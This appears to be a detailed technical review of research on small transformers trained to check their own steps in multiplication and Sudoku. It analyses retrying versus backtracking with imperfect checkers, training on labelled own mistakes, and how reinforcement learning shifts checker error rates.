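The paper uses e+ and e− inconsistently. Its first definitions read as joint probabilities, which would make e+ the chance that a step is both wrong and accepted. With μ = 0.8, an e+ of 0.2 would then mean that the checker accepts every wrong step. But the proofs multiply e+ by 1 − μ, which makes sense only if e+ is the share of wrong steps that the checker accepts, as in the list above.

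### Retrying

When the network proposes a step from a good state, there are three possible outcomes:

- The step is correct and the checker accepts it, with probability c = μ(1 − e−).
- The step is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability w = (1 − μ)e+.
- The checker rejects the step, with probability r = 1 − c − w.

A rejection leaves the state as it was, so the network simply tries again until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted step is correct is therefore

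c / (c + w) = μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+],

and the chance of solving the whole problem is this number to the power n.

In the paper's example, 80% of proposed steps are correct (μ = 0.8), and the checker rejects 30% of correct steps (e− = 0.3) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (e+ = 0.2). Of 100 proposals, it accepts 56 correct steps and 4 wrong ones and rejects the other 40, so 93.3% of accepted steps are correct. Ten steps in a row are then all correct 50% of the time, compared with 11% without checking.

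Retrying beats not checking if c / (c + w) is greater than μ. Multiplying out and dividing by μ gives

1 − e− > μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+.

Subtracting μ(1 − e−) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ leaves 1 − e− > e+, or

e+ + e− < 1.

To raise accuracy, the checker only has to accept a larger share of correct steps than of wrong ones. If it rejects steps at random, the rate at which it rejects correct steps and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones add up to 1, and retrying doesn't change accuracy. The requirement is the same for weak and strong networks because it doesn't depend on step accuracy.

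*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule for any solver with a checker. In this form, a check multiplies the odds of being correct by (1 − e−) / e+. In the example, the odds before checking are 4 to 1 and the factor is 3.5, which gives odds of 14 to 1, or a 93.3% probability of being correct. Aksu points out that a checker with a factor below 1 is still useful, because reversing its verdicts gives a factor above 1.

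### Why wrongful rejections cost more

The formula for accuracy assumes that the network can try as often as it needs to. Yu and colleagues show that a correct solution takes on average

n / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

attempts. This is about 17 attempts for ten steps in the example.

Both kinds of error lower accuracy, but rejecting more correct steps (e−) increases the number of attempts, while accepting more wrong steps (e+) reduces it. If e− doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, accuracy falls to 88.9% per step and ten steps take about 28 attempts. If e+ rises from 0.2 to 0.35 instead, accuracy falls by the same amount, but ten steps take only about 16 attempts.

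When the number of attempts is limited, a very strict checker can be useless even if it meets the condition. If it rejects 90% of correct steps and accepts 5% of wrong ones, retrying raises step accuracy from 80% to 88.9%, but ten accepted steps take about 111 attempts. Yu and colleagues allowed 64 steps in their tests, including rejected ones, after which the network continued without checking.

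The priorities are reversed when attempts take little compute. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests reject a correct program, the model only has to try again, but wrong programs that pass the tests limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes.

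### When backtracking beats retrying

Retrying can't repair a wrong step once the checker has accepted it. The network stays on the resulting hopeless state until the checker accepts some further step, and eventually gives a wrong answer. Backtracking allows only m attempts per state. If all of them fail, the network rejects the step that led to this state and returns to the previous state, as long as that state has attempts left.

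Let gₜ be the chance that an attempt from a good state with t steps to go ends in rejection, either immediately or because the network comes back later. Let hₜ be the same chance for a hopeless state. Both start at 0 for t = 0, and then

hₜ = f + (1 − f) hₜ₋₁ᵐ,

gₜ = r + c gₜ₋₁ᵐ + w hₜ₋₁ᵐ.

The last two terms of gₜ cover cases where the checker accepts a step but all m attempts from the next state fail. The chance of getting past a state with t steps to go is c(1 + gₜ + … + gₜᵐ⁻¹), and accuracy is the product of these chances for t = 1 to n. The table applies the formulas to the example, with f = 0.8.

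| Steps needed | No checking | Retrying | Backtracking, 2 attempts per state | Backtracking, 4 attempts per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 93% | 78% | 91% |
| 5 | 33% | 71% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% | 41% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 25% | 35% | 76% |

Backtracking does worse on short problems, where the network sometimes gives up on a good state after a few wrongful rejections. On long problems it does much better. Yu and colleagues prove that it beats retrying on sufficiently long problems exactly when two conditions hold:

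- f is greater than r, so the checker rejects more steps from hopeless states than from good ones.
- m is greater than 1 / (1 − r), which is the average number of attempts that retrying needs for each accepted step.

In the example, r is 0.4 and f is 0.8, so any m of two or more is enough. Four rejections in a row happen 41% of the time on a hopeless state but only 2.6% of the time on a good one, so they are good evidence of an earlier mistake.

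A narrower range of m, from 1 / c to 1 / (1 − f), keeps accuracy from collapsing as problems get longer. In the example, this means two to five attempts. With at least 1 / c attempts, a good state yields on average at least one accepted correct step, so the right path tends to continue. With at most 1 / (1 − f) attempts, a hopeless state yields on average no more than one accepted step, so wrong paths die out. With six or more attempts, some wrong paths go on indefinitely, and accuracy slowly falls towards zero as problems get longer. With unlimited attempts, backtracking is the same as retrying.

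This is why the two tasks should differ. In multiplication, a wrong running sum isn't visibly wrong, so the checker is no more likely to reject the next step than it was before the mistake. The rate f is then about equal to r, and backtracking doesn't raise accuracy. In Sudoku, mistakes tend to become visible on the board, which should raise f. The tests by Yu and colleagues broadly fit this explanation, with a clear advantage for backtracking only in Sudoku.

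Backtracking can help even when the checker's score for the current step is useless. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example of a checker that scores partial answers one step late. It can't help choose the next step, but it shows whether the previous one was good. Their method moves forward or back at random, with probabilities based on the scores. They prove that if the score of the finished answer is exact, moderate errors in the earlier scores do not build up with length. However, the number of moves grows with at least the square of the length. The method is also meant to produce all correct answers in the right proportions, which is a broader goal than accuracy.

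### Steps of unequal difficulty

Real problems mix easy and hard steps. Suppose five of the ten steps in the example are always correct and the other five have an accuracy of 0.6, so the average is still 0.8. Retrying then solves 42% of problems instead of 50%, and the network without checking solves 8% instead of 11%. Retrying still helps because the condition e+ + e− < 1 does not depend on μ.

Accuracy suffers more when some errors are harder to detect than others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates this effect for answers that must pass several checks in a row. In his example, half the answers are initially right and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five of them would be right. With a moderate correlation between the checks, the figure is 95.3%, so the share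 of wrong answers is about 20 times as high. This happens because the errors left after each check are mostly those that the checker tends to miss. If it always misses 10% of errors, a model that is right 80% of the time can't get above 97.6%, however many times its answers are checked.

Such shared blind spots are likely when one network both proposes and checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models without being told which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the analysis accounted for some checkers being lenient and some errors being hard to spot.

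### When repeated attempts get worse

The theory also assumes that the tenth attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first. But states with many rejected attempts are more likely to be ones the network handles badly, so μ tends to fall and e− to rise with each attempt, even though a rejection changes neither the network nor its input. Stroebl and colleagues saw a similar effect in programming, where the problems that needed many attempts were harder, and programs that passed the tests on these problems were more often wrong. When wrong programs counted against the score, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

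In the example, the checker rejects 40 of every 100 first proposals, and 24 of those 40 are correct. Retrying therefore raises accuracy only if more than 24 of the 40 retries (60%) end in a correct step. If the checker's error rates stay the same, the network must be right on more than 30% of its later proposals, compared with 80% of its first ones.

Despite this wide margin, checking could still lower accuracy because of how the experiments are designed. In testing, the checker of Yu and colleagues always gives its most probable verdict, so it never changes its verdict on the same step from the same state. In the extreme case, each state has only one correct step and the checker always rejects it in 30% of states. If the network keeps trying until the checker accepts a step, it always goes wrong in those states and is right 95% of the time in the other 70%. Overall step accuracy is then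 about 67%, below the 80% without checking, even though e− is still 0.3 and e+ is still 0.2. The real effect should be smaller in multiplication, where there are usually several correct next steps because the network can choose which digit to clear.

Yu and colleagues give a stricter condition that guarantees a benefit when attempts get worse:

e₁− / [k(1 − μ₁)] + max e+ < 1.

Here e₁− and μ₁ are the rates on the first attempt, and max e+ is the highest wrongful acceptance rate on any attempt. k is the smallest ratio of the chance of an accepted correct step on one attempt to that chance on the previous attempt. With μ₁ = 0.8, e+ = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the condition requires e₁− to be below 14.4%, whereas the simple condition only requires it to be below 80%. If μ₁ is 0.95, the limit falls to 3.6%, because a network that is nearly always right at first has few errors to catch, and each wrongful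 rejection replaces a correct step with a retry that is more likely to be wrong.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The original example fails it even when attempts do not get worse (k = 1), although retrying clearly helps there. The proof leaves out the retries that follow a wrongful rejection, and many of those succeed.

Measurements suggest that the margin can be small for large models. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in its training data, retries repaired 16.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 76.5% of right ones. At those rates, retrying raises accuracy only if more than 76.5 / (16.1 + 76.5), or 82.6%, of rejected answers are wrong. In the example of Yu and colleagues, retrying helps even though only 40% of rejected steps are wrong, because a retry succeeds 93% of the time.

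### Other theories of self-correction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe a model that revises its whole answer in every round, without a separate accept-or-reject decision. If K is the chance that it keeps a right answer and F the chance that it fixes a wrong one, the accuracy after many rounds approaches

F / (1 − K + F).

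With K = 0.95 and F = 0.2, this limit is 80%. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts at 60% improves, but one that starts at 90% gets worse. In the theory of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, a better first proposal always gives a better result, because the process stops once the checker accepts an answer. Yang and colleagues found that their formula closely matched the results of five rounds of revision in tests on eight language models.

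Voting needs no checker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a language model proposes each step repeatedly until one candidate leads by a fixed number of votes. With a step accuracy of 0.8, one wrong alternative and a lead of two votes, the correct step wins 94% of the time, after about three proposals on average. Retrying in the example reaches 93% with fewer than two proposals on average, but each proposal must also be checked. Voting fails on any state where the network's most frequent proposal is wrong, whereas a good checker can reject that proposal.

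Retrying and voting both waste the information in failed attempts. After a rejection, Yu and colleagues' network sees the same state again, with no record of its earlier attempts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that a transformer can do better if its input includes its earlier attempts and their scores. They construct one that combines several specialised networks and learns from the scores which of them suits the problem, so its chance of success rises with each attempt. They do not prove that ordinary training would produce such a transformer.

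Whether a network learns to backtrack may depend on its training examples. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a simple model of finding a path through a graph. Imitating only the shortest paths may not teach the learner to return from a dead end, and its search can then take exponentially long. With reinforcement learning, it practises on its own failed paths and learns to go back efficiently. The example solutions of Yu and colleagues also never return to an earlier state, but their network does not need to learn to backtrack because the surrounding program goes back after m rejections.

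## What small transformers gain from learning to check their steps

The theory of retrying and backtracking takes a checker's error rates as given. Yu and colleagues measured these rates in networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters trained only on examples, before any reinforcement learning. Learning to check could improve the steps a network proposed, even if it never used its checks while solving. Using the checks could also catch steps that were still wrong.

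### How the networks learn to check

Yu and colleagues first trained each network to solve problems from worked solutions, then had it go through the training problems again and generate steps at each state. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens come up more often, to get varied steps. A program labelled every step as right or wrong. The network then made three more passes through the data, with the labelled steps mixed in with the original worked solutions, so it learned to judge its own mistakes.

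Yu and colleagues tried giving either one label to the whole step or a separate label to each of its elements. In multiplication, an element is a product of two digits or an addition, so the step from 27 × 34 + 0 to 27 × 4 + 810 has labels for 7 × 3, for 2 × 3 and for the additions that follow. In Sudoku, each of the 81 cells gets a label, which is negative if its digit conflicts with another or replaces a different digit already on the board. One negative label is enough to reject the step.

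Unlike the multiplication labels, the Sudoku labels cover only changed digits and broken rules, so a network that learned them perfectly would still accept a wrong guess that doesn't yet break a rule.

### Better steps with the checking switched off

To isolate the first effect, Yu and colleagues tested the networks without letting them use their checks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

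| Problems | Parameters | Never learned to check | One label per step | One label per element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, easy | 1M | 23.6 | 95.8 | 22.0 |
| | 4M | 92.0 | 97.7 | 94.5 |
| | 16M | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Multiplication, hard | 1M | 2.0 | 52.7 | 2.2 |
| | 4M | 37.3 | 56.9 | 43.4 |
| | 16M | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| Sudoku, easy | 1M | 1.4 | 33.0 | 17.4 |
| | 4M | 52.2 | 92.1 | 54.4 |
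| | 16M | 95.7 | 97.1 | 93.0 |
| Sudoku, hard | 1M | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| | 4M | 3.3 | 40.9 | 5.2 |
| | 16M | 48.8 | 50.1 | 46.9 |

Learning to check steps raised the smallest network's accuracy on easy multiplication from 23.6% to 95.8%, and the 4M network's accuracy on easy Sudoku from 52.2% to 92.1%. The 16M networks gained little or nothing on problems within the range of difficulty they were trained on. Yu and colleagues count 9 of the 12 networks as helped, meaning that accuracy rose in at least one range of difficulty and fell in none. The exceptions were the 1M multiplication network with per-element labels, the 16M multiplication network with single labels, and the 16M Sudoku network with per-element labels.

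Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to check acts as a regulariser, an extra training task that pushes a network towards more general internal representations. They add that a single label is harder to learn and so has a stronger effect, while a long series of labels can overload a very small network. In multiplication, learning to check may help for a simpler reason, which is that it also trains the network to calculate. To judge in one token whether 27 × 4 + 810 has the same value as 27 × 34 + 0, a network more or less has to work out the right result. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

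The networks that learned to check also saw the worked solutions three more times, which may explain some of their improvement. It can't explain all of it, because the 1M multiplication network with per-element labels got the same number of extra passes and stayed at 22.0%. Chance is harder to rule out because Yu and colleagues trained each network only once, explaining that error bars would have taken several months of computing. Valle and Reid found with their bracket puzzles that a single run of such a small network can mislead. The pattern across sizes and tasks is better evidence than the 72-point jump alone.

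*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models trained only to judge their own answers solved about as many mathematics problems as models trained to solve them.

### Checking while solving

The next table covers hard problems and adds the checker's error rates (e+ for wrong steps accepted, e− for correct steps rejected). Yu and colleagues measured these rates during retrying by comparing the network's verdicts with a program's. All figures are percentages.

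| Task, hard problems | Parameters | Labels | e+ | e− | No checking | Retrying | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1M | One per step | 3.8 | 37.6 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 35.5 |
| | 4M | One per step | 2.4 | 23.6 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| | 4M | One per element | 3.3 | 25.1 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 42.4 |
| | 16M | One per step | 1.4 | 13.9 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
| | 16M | One per element | 2.5 | 7.0 | 65.9 | 76.4 | 73.5 |
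| Sudoku | 4M | One per step | 41.3 | 1.9 | 40.9 | 46.3 | 53.3 |
| | 4M | One per element | 17.3 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 45.7 |
| | 16M | One per step | 50.5 | 4.3 | 50.1 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| | 16M | One per element | 15.4 | 0.1 | 46.9 | 57.9 | 70.7 |

Retrying helped every 4M and 16M network on hard problems. It lowered the 1M multiplication network's score by eight points, even though that network's two error rates add up to 41%, below the 100% at which retrying should stop helping under the simple theory. About 63% of the steps this network rejected were correct, so retrying could help only if more than 63% of the replacements were correct. The network's first attempts were right 81% of the time, but its later attempts were evidently much less accurate.

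In multiplication, the checkers accept few wrong steps but reject many correct ones. In Sudoku, they rarely reject a legal board but often miss a broken rule, such as a duplicate digit, probably because one bad cell among 81 is easy to miss when the checker has to give its verdict in a single token. Labelling each cell lets the network write out its check, much as a solver writes out its steps, and e+ falls from 50.5% to 15.4% for the 16M network.

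On hard puzzles, the 16M Sudoku network with per-element labels benefited from learning to check only when it used the checks. Without them, it solved 46.9% of the puzzles, compared with 48.8% for the network that had never learned to check. With checks and backtracking, it solved 70.7%, the best supervised result on hard Sudokus.

### Why backtracking helped only in Sudoku

Backtracking returns to an earlier state after four rejected attempts. In multiplication, it did worse than retrying in 17 of the 18 comparisons that Yu and colleagues report, and it tied in the other. The theory predicts this. A wrong running sum looks like any other number, so four rejections in a row show only that the network or its checker handles the current state badly, and going back usually discards correct work.

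In Sudoku, a wrong guess eventually becomes visible on the board, and the model can then backtrack and try another digit. This would explain the rise from 57.9% to 70.7%. The explanation fits the results well, but Yu and colleagues did not report how often their checkers reject steps from hopeless states, so nobody has tested it directly.

Backtracking also needs a checker that seldom rejects correct steps. On easy Sudokus, the 1M network with single labels solved 32.4% with retrying but only 2.4% with backtracking, while its checker rejected 44% of correct steps. The 16M network with single labels also lost about five points on easy puzzles. The benefit of backtracking depends on the task in language models too. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, found that language models that search and backtrack within one long chain of thought beat parallel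 independent attempts on Sudoku but did worse on CountDown, where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic.

### Problems beyond the training range

Accuracy fell sharply on out-of-distribution problems. The best supervised networks solved 9.4% of multiplications with nine or ten digits and 14.4% of Sudokus with 54 to 62 blanks. Both were 16M networks trained with per-element labels, and almost all others scored below 7%.

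In multiplication, learning to check raised the network's accuracy from 2.5% to 9.2% even when it did no checking during the test, and retrying added only 0.2 points. In Sudoku, the network solved 0.7% of puzzles without checking, 8.2% with retrying and 14.4% with backtracking, so nearly the whole score came from using the checks during the test.

The error rates suggest that checking carries over to OOD problems better in Sudoku than in multiplication. This is probably because a Sudoku board always has the same 81 cells and rules, however many blanks it started with, while a longer multiplication involves longer numbers than the network has seen. On OOD Sudoku puzzles, the per-element checker still rejected only 0.1% of correct steps, though its e+ rose from 15.4% to 28.3%. In multiplication, the single-label checker of the 16M network rejected 13.9% of correct steps on hard problems and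 86.4% on OOD ones.

### How well the theory predicts the results

Yu and colleagues report enough measurements to test their theory's numerical predictions, but they don't make the comparison. The table below is a separate calculation that puts the measured rates of the 16M multiplication networks into the formulas. It assumes five steps for a hard problem and six for an OOD problem, about the average number of different non-zero digits in the longer factor.

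| Problems | Labels | Step accuracy μ | No checking: predicted | No checking: observed | Retrying: predicted | Retrying: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | One per step | 79.6% | 32% | 65.2% | 98% | 76.7% |
| Hard | One per element | 80.0% | 33% | 65.9% | 97% | 76.4% |
| OOD | One per step | 75.2% | 18% | 1.1% | 83% | 1.3% |
| OOD | One per element | 47.9% | 1% | 9.2% | 53% | 9.4% |

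The third row is the most extreme. With μ = 0.752, e+ = 0.013 and e− = 0.864, the checker would accept about 102 correct steps and 3 wrong ones out of 1,000 proposals. Around 97% of accepted steps would then be correct. Six in a row would be correct 83% of the time, but the network solved 1.3% of the problems.

The limit on attempts explains only a small part of the gap. At these rates, each accepted step takes about 9.5 attempts, so six steps take about 57, close to the 64 allowed. In roughly a third of the problems, the network would reach the limit before the sixth step and have to finish without checking. Including this lowers the prediction from 83% to 73%.

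The assumption that all steps are equally hard causes larger errors. Even without checking, the formula predicts 18%, while the network got 1.1%. At a step accuracy of 75.2%, a six-step problem contains one or two wrong steps on average, and if those mistakes fell at random, some problems would have none. Almost every problem had at least one, so nearly all of them probably contain a step that the network can't do, such as an addition to a running sum longer than any in training. In the other three rows the formula's prediction is too low, which suggests that many of the mistakes there are concentrated in a minority of problems. Average step accuracy can therefore be misleading. The single-label network had a much higher μ on OOD problems than the per-element one but solved far fewer of them.

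The theory also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Yu and colleagues measured error rates on first attempts only, because a network can get stuck on one state and repeat the same error many times. In multiplication, the first attempt always uses the most probable tokens, while later attempts are random draws. If a network can't do a step, more draws will seldom help. Its proposed steps are rejected until its attempts run out, and then it continues without checking. That would explain why checking made almost no difference on out-of-distribution problems, where the score was 1.3% with retrying and 1.1% without. Even on hard problems within the trained range, retrying corrected only about a third of failures, when under the theory it should have corrected nearly all of them.

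The theory also overestimates the benefit in Sudoku, partly for a different reason. The 16M network with per-element labels had a step accuracy of 92.5% on hard puzzles. About ten steps at that rate would give its observed accuracy without checking, and for that many steps the formula predicts 88% with retrying. The network reached 57.9%. Yu and colleagues probably measured these rates with the same rule-based program that wrote the labels. If so, a legal but wrong guess counts as a correct step, and the theory would treat a board as good when it already has no solution.

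Retrying should help when e+ and e− add up to less than 1. This simple condition held in all 36 combinations of network and difficulty that Yu and colleagues measured, but retrying still lowered accuracy in 11 of them, though by more than two points in only one. So the condition predicts fairly well whether checking will do serious harm, but not how much it will help.

### Own mistakes and invented ones

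Yu and colleagues' networks learned from their own labelled mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on artificial mistakes, using products of two four-digit numbers and 4 × 4 Sudokus. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards but far larger than Yu and colleagues' networks. In a fifth of the worked solutions, a program inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

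Learning to check steps raised multiplication accuracy by less than five points over training on clean solutions. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third. The models were good at recognising inserted mistakes but much worse at recognising natural ones, made by their counterparts trained on clean solutions. In Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of inserted mistakes but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, the same model recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original error.

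The inserted mistakes were realistic. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 solutions with natural mistakes, and for at least 95% of the solutions, one of these matched the natural error exactly. They conclude that it isn't enough for the training data to contain the right kinds of error, because a model's own errors depend on the context in which it makes them. Mistakes to which the model assigns a high probability are presumably also harder for it to detect.

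By contrast, the 16M multiplication network of Yu and colleagues, trained on its own mistakes, caught 98.6% of its wrong steps on hard problems. That supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion, but the experiments differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues' program removes a rejected step before the next attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues' models still have the wrong step in their input when they write the correction, which may make the mistake easier to copy.

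Training on artificial mistakes can improve accuracy if it starts early enough. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on generated school mathematics problems, in which the usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. They first had the model retry when a detector flagged a mistake. On the hardest problems in one set, with 23 operations instead of the 15 or fewer in training, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The detector was 99% accurate overall but recognised only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made. When Ye and colleagues instead put mistakes with immediate corrections into the pretraining text, keeping the total amount of text the same, accuracy rose from 78% to 95%. Pretraining a model on clean solutions and then adjusting a small number of its parameters on such examples did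 not give the same gain.

Training a model on its own mistakes is harmful if they aren't labeled as mistakes. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), networks learned to add longer numbers by training on their own answers to slightly longer sums. They tolerated a certain share of wrong answers, but further rounds of training reinforced the errors. Yu and colleagues' networks learned to check their steps from wrong steps that were labeled. Without the labels, the same steps could have taught the networks to make those errors more often.

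## Whether reinforcement learning improves the checking

In the supervised training described above, a program labeled which of the network's steps were wrong. In RL the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, so the network's checking can improve only indirectly, through solutions that succeeded because it rejected a bad step. Two studies of multiplication reach opposite conclusions about whether this happens, although their measurements are much closer. Yu and colleagues found that RL mostly made their small networks more lenient checkers, while Zhao and colleagues found that it taught a large language model to reject wrong answers.

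### What the reward can teach

In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, GRPO compares eight attempts at each training problem. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token in an attempt, including those that accept or reject a step, more or less probable according to that score. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the network learns nothing from that problem.

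Yu and colleagues made two changes to this method. The first gives rejected steps no credit when the solution succeeds, but still credits the verdicts on them. Without it, networks that had to label every element relied too much on checking and wrote needlessly long solutions. The second uses a program to cut off an attempt once it contains a clear error, so that training doesn't penalize correct later steps for an earlier mistake. This saved training time but hardly affected final accuracy.

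The reward is only a weak training signal for checking, because rejecting a wrong step increases the reward only if a later attempt at that step succeeds. If the network can't do the step at all, its final answer will be wrong whether it accepts the error or rejects it.

### Better steps and more lenient checks

RL raised accuracy on hard in-distribution problems by at least three points in 24 of 42 comparisons, 18 of them in multiplication. The table shows percentages for hard problems before and after RL. The sum of e+ and e− is 0 for a perfect checker and 100 for one that rejects steps at random.

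| Task | Parameters | Labels | e+ | e− | Sum | No checking | Retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1M | One per step | 3.8 → 20.3 | 37.6 → 20.0 | 41.4 → 40.3 | 52.7 → 50.0 | 44.6 → 44.0 |
| | 4M | One per step | 2.4 → 55.5 | 23.6 → 1.8 | 26.0 → 57.3 | 56.9 → 73.6 | 62.2 → 77.0 |
| | 4M | One per element | 3.3 → 24.2 | 25.1 → 5.0 | 28.4 → 29.2 | 43.4 → 63.0 | 47.6 → 64.3 |
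| | 16M | One per step | 1.4 → 9.3 | 13.9 → 1.1 | 15.3 → 10.4 | 65.2 → 75.2 | 76.7 → 81.1 |
| | 16M | One per element | 2.5 → 25.2 | 7.0 → 3.1 | 9.5 → 28.3 | 65.9 → 76.3 | 76.4 → 77.8 |
| Sudoku | 4M | One per step | 41.3 → 70.0 | 1.9 → 1.4 | 43.2 → 71.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 46.3 → 53.8 |
| | 4M | One per element | 17.3 → 12.8 | 0.2 → 1.8 | 17.5 → 14.6 | 5.2 → 5.6 | 16.9 → 24.7 |
| | 16M | One per step | 50.5 → 75.8 | 4.3 → 4.3 | 54.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 51.7 | 53.1 → 58.0 |
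| | 16M | One per element | 15.4 → 15.9 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 15.5 → 16.0 | 46.9 → 46.7 | 57.9 → 60.4 |

The 4M multiplication network with one label per step changed most. Its accuracy with retrying rose from 62.2% to 77.0%, while its checker went from accepting 2.4% of wrong steps to accepting 55.5% and almost stopped rejecting correct steps. By these figures, the checker became more lenient without becoming better.

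But the error rates in that row may be a mistake. Yu and colleagues report nearly the same rates after RL for the 1M multiplication network with per-element labels. Ten of the twelve figures, across three ranges of difficulty and two ways of using the checks, agree to the first decimal. The two networks differ in size and labels, so such a close match is unlikely to be chance. One set is probably a copying error, though it is unclear which. The other multiplication networks in the table also show e+ rising and e− falling, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on that row.

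e+ can also rise without the checker getting worse, because if RL removes the mistakes that were easy to spot, the remaining ones are harder to catch. But this can't fully explain the results for the 16M multiplication network with per-element labels. Its step accuracy on hard problems rose from 80.0% to 85.9%, yet of 1,000 first proposals, it wrongly accepted about 5 before RL and 36 afterwards. Wrongful rejections fell from 56 to 27, so the total number of wrong verdicts hardly changed, but more of them were acceptances.

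The 16M multiplication network with single labels is an exception. The sum of its two error rates fell from 15.3% to 10.4%, so its verdicts became more lenient but also somewhat more informative. Overall, Yu and colleagues found 25 cases in which e− fell by more than five points. In 20 of them e+ rose, and the other five were all on easy problems.

According to Yu and colleagues, the shift occurs because wrongful rejections use up the limited number of attempts in training. The network can also make this change by adjusting a few parameters in its last layer. But the limit may not be tight. At the 4M per-element network's original error rates, the formula for expected attempts gives about ten for a five-step problem, and the tests allowed 64 steps. The limit probably matters mainly in states where the network rejects one attempt after another. Another likely reason for the shift is that retries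 often fail, so a network that rejects a correct step may not find it again.

In multiplication, most of the improvement came from better steps. With its checks switched off, the 16M per-element network improved from 65.9% to 76.3%, and the benefit of retrying shrank from 10.5 points to 1.5. A 4M network that had never learned to check gained more, rising from 37.3% to 65.6%.

In Sudoku, by contrast, accuracy without checks barely changed, but the benefit of retrying grew for all four networks in the table. For the 4M per-element network, it rose from 11.7 to 19.1 points, and e+ fell while e− stayed below 2%. This checker improved, although the evidence comes from a single training run.

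### No lasting gain on out-of-distribution problems

Yu and colleagues count 8 of 42 out-of-distribution results that improved by at least one point after reinforcement learning, but their accuracy figures show only 6. The other two are for the 4M Sudoku network with single labels, where they list the final accuracies, 4.9% for retrying and 6.9% for backtracking, as gains. The actual gains were 0.9 and 0.2 points. Four other results fell by at least a point, including the best supervised score on out-of-distribution Sudokus, which dropped from 14.4% to 12.0%.

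RL sometimes made the steps themselves less accurate on longer problems. The step accuracy of the 16M multiplication network with single labels fell from 75.2% to 44.8% on out-of-distribution problems. After RL, its checker accepted 80.3% of wrong steps and rejected 39.3% of correct ones. These error rates add up to more than 100%, so the checker was more likely to reject a correct step than a wrong one. Before RL, they added up to 87.7%.

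The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the algorithm. Yu and colleagues tried PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. PPO helped the 4M multiplication network that never checks almost as much as GRPO did. But with retrying, the 16M per-element network's accuracy on hard multiplication fell from 76.4% to 68.6% after PPO. They suspect that a tiny network can't estimate rewards well when solutions also contain checks.

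### When the networks choose to check

Developers of large models have reported that reinforcement learning makes models check their work more often. To test this in small networks, Yu and colleagues trained some on equal numbers of full and empty checks, so that a network could accept a step without checking it. Empty checks are easier to learn, so the networks usually skipped checking at first.

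The effect of RL on checking depended on the sampling temperature during training. With a temperature of 1.25, the 4M multiplication network checked much more often after RL, especially on hard problems. With a temperature of 1, it still checked rarely. The 16M network also checked more after training at 1.25, but the 1M network changed little. Yu and colleagues conclude that RL encourages checking when the network can find better steps by trying again. A higher temperature makes retries more varied and also produces more wrong steps to catch. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

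A further experiment held the quality of the checks constant, so the 4M multiplication network could learn when to check but not how to check better. Whenever the network checked a step, a program replaced its verdict with the correct one and then added random errors at a chosen rate. In both versions of the experiment, the checks accepted 10% of wrong steps. When they also rejected 10% of correct steps, the network checked 59.8% of its steps after 25 rounds of RL. When they rejected 40%, it stopped checking altogether.

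The simple theory, which assumes unlimited attempts, predicts that checks with error rates of 10% and 40% should still raise accuracy. The experiment supports the explanation that wrongful rejections discourage checking. It also shows that RL can teach a network to stop using a check that would be useful with more time.

Networks that could skip checks sometimes did better than those that had to check every step. On hard Sudokus with backtracking, the 4M network with optional checks solved 61.3% after RL, compared with 47.7% for the one with compulsory per-element checks. At 16M, the network with optional checks solved slightly fewer, 70.9% compared with 72.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that compulsory checks may make a network depend on them and learn better steps more slowly.

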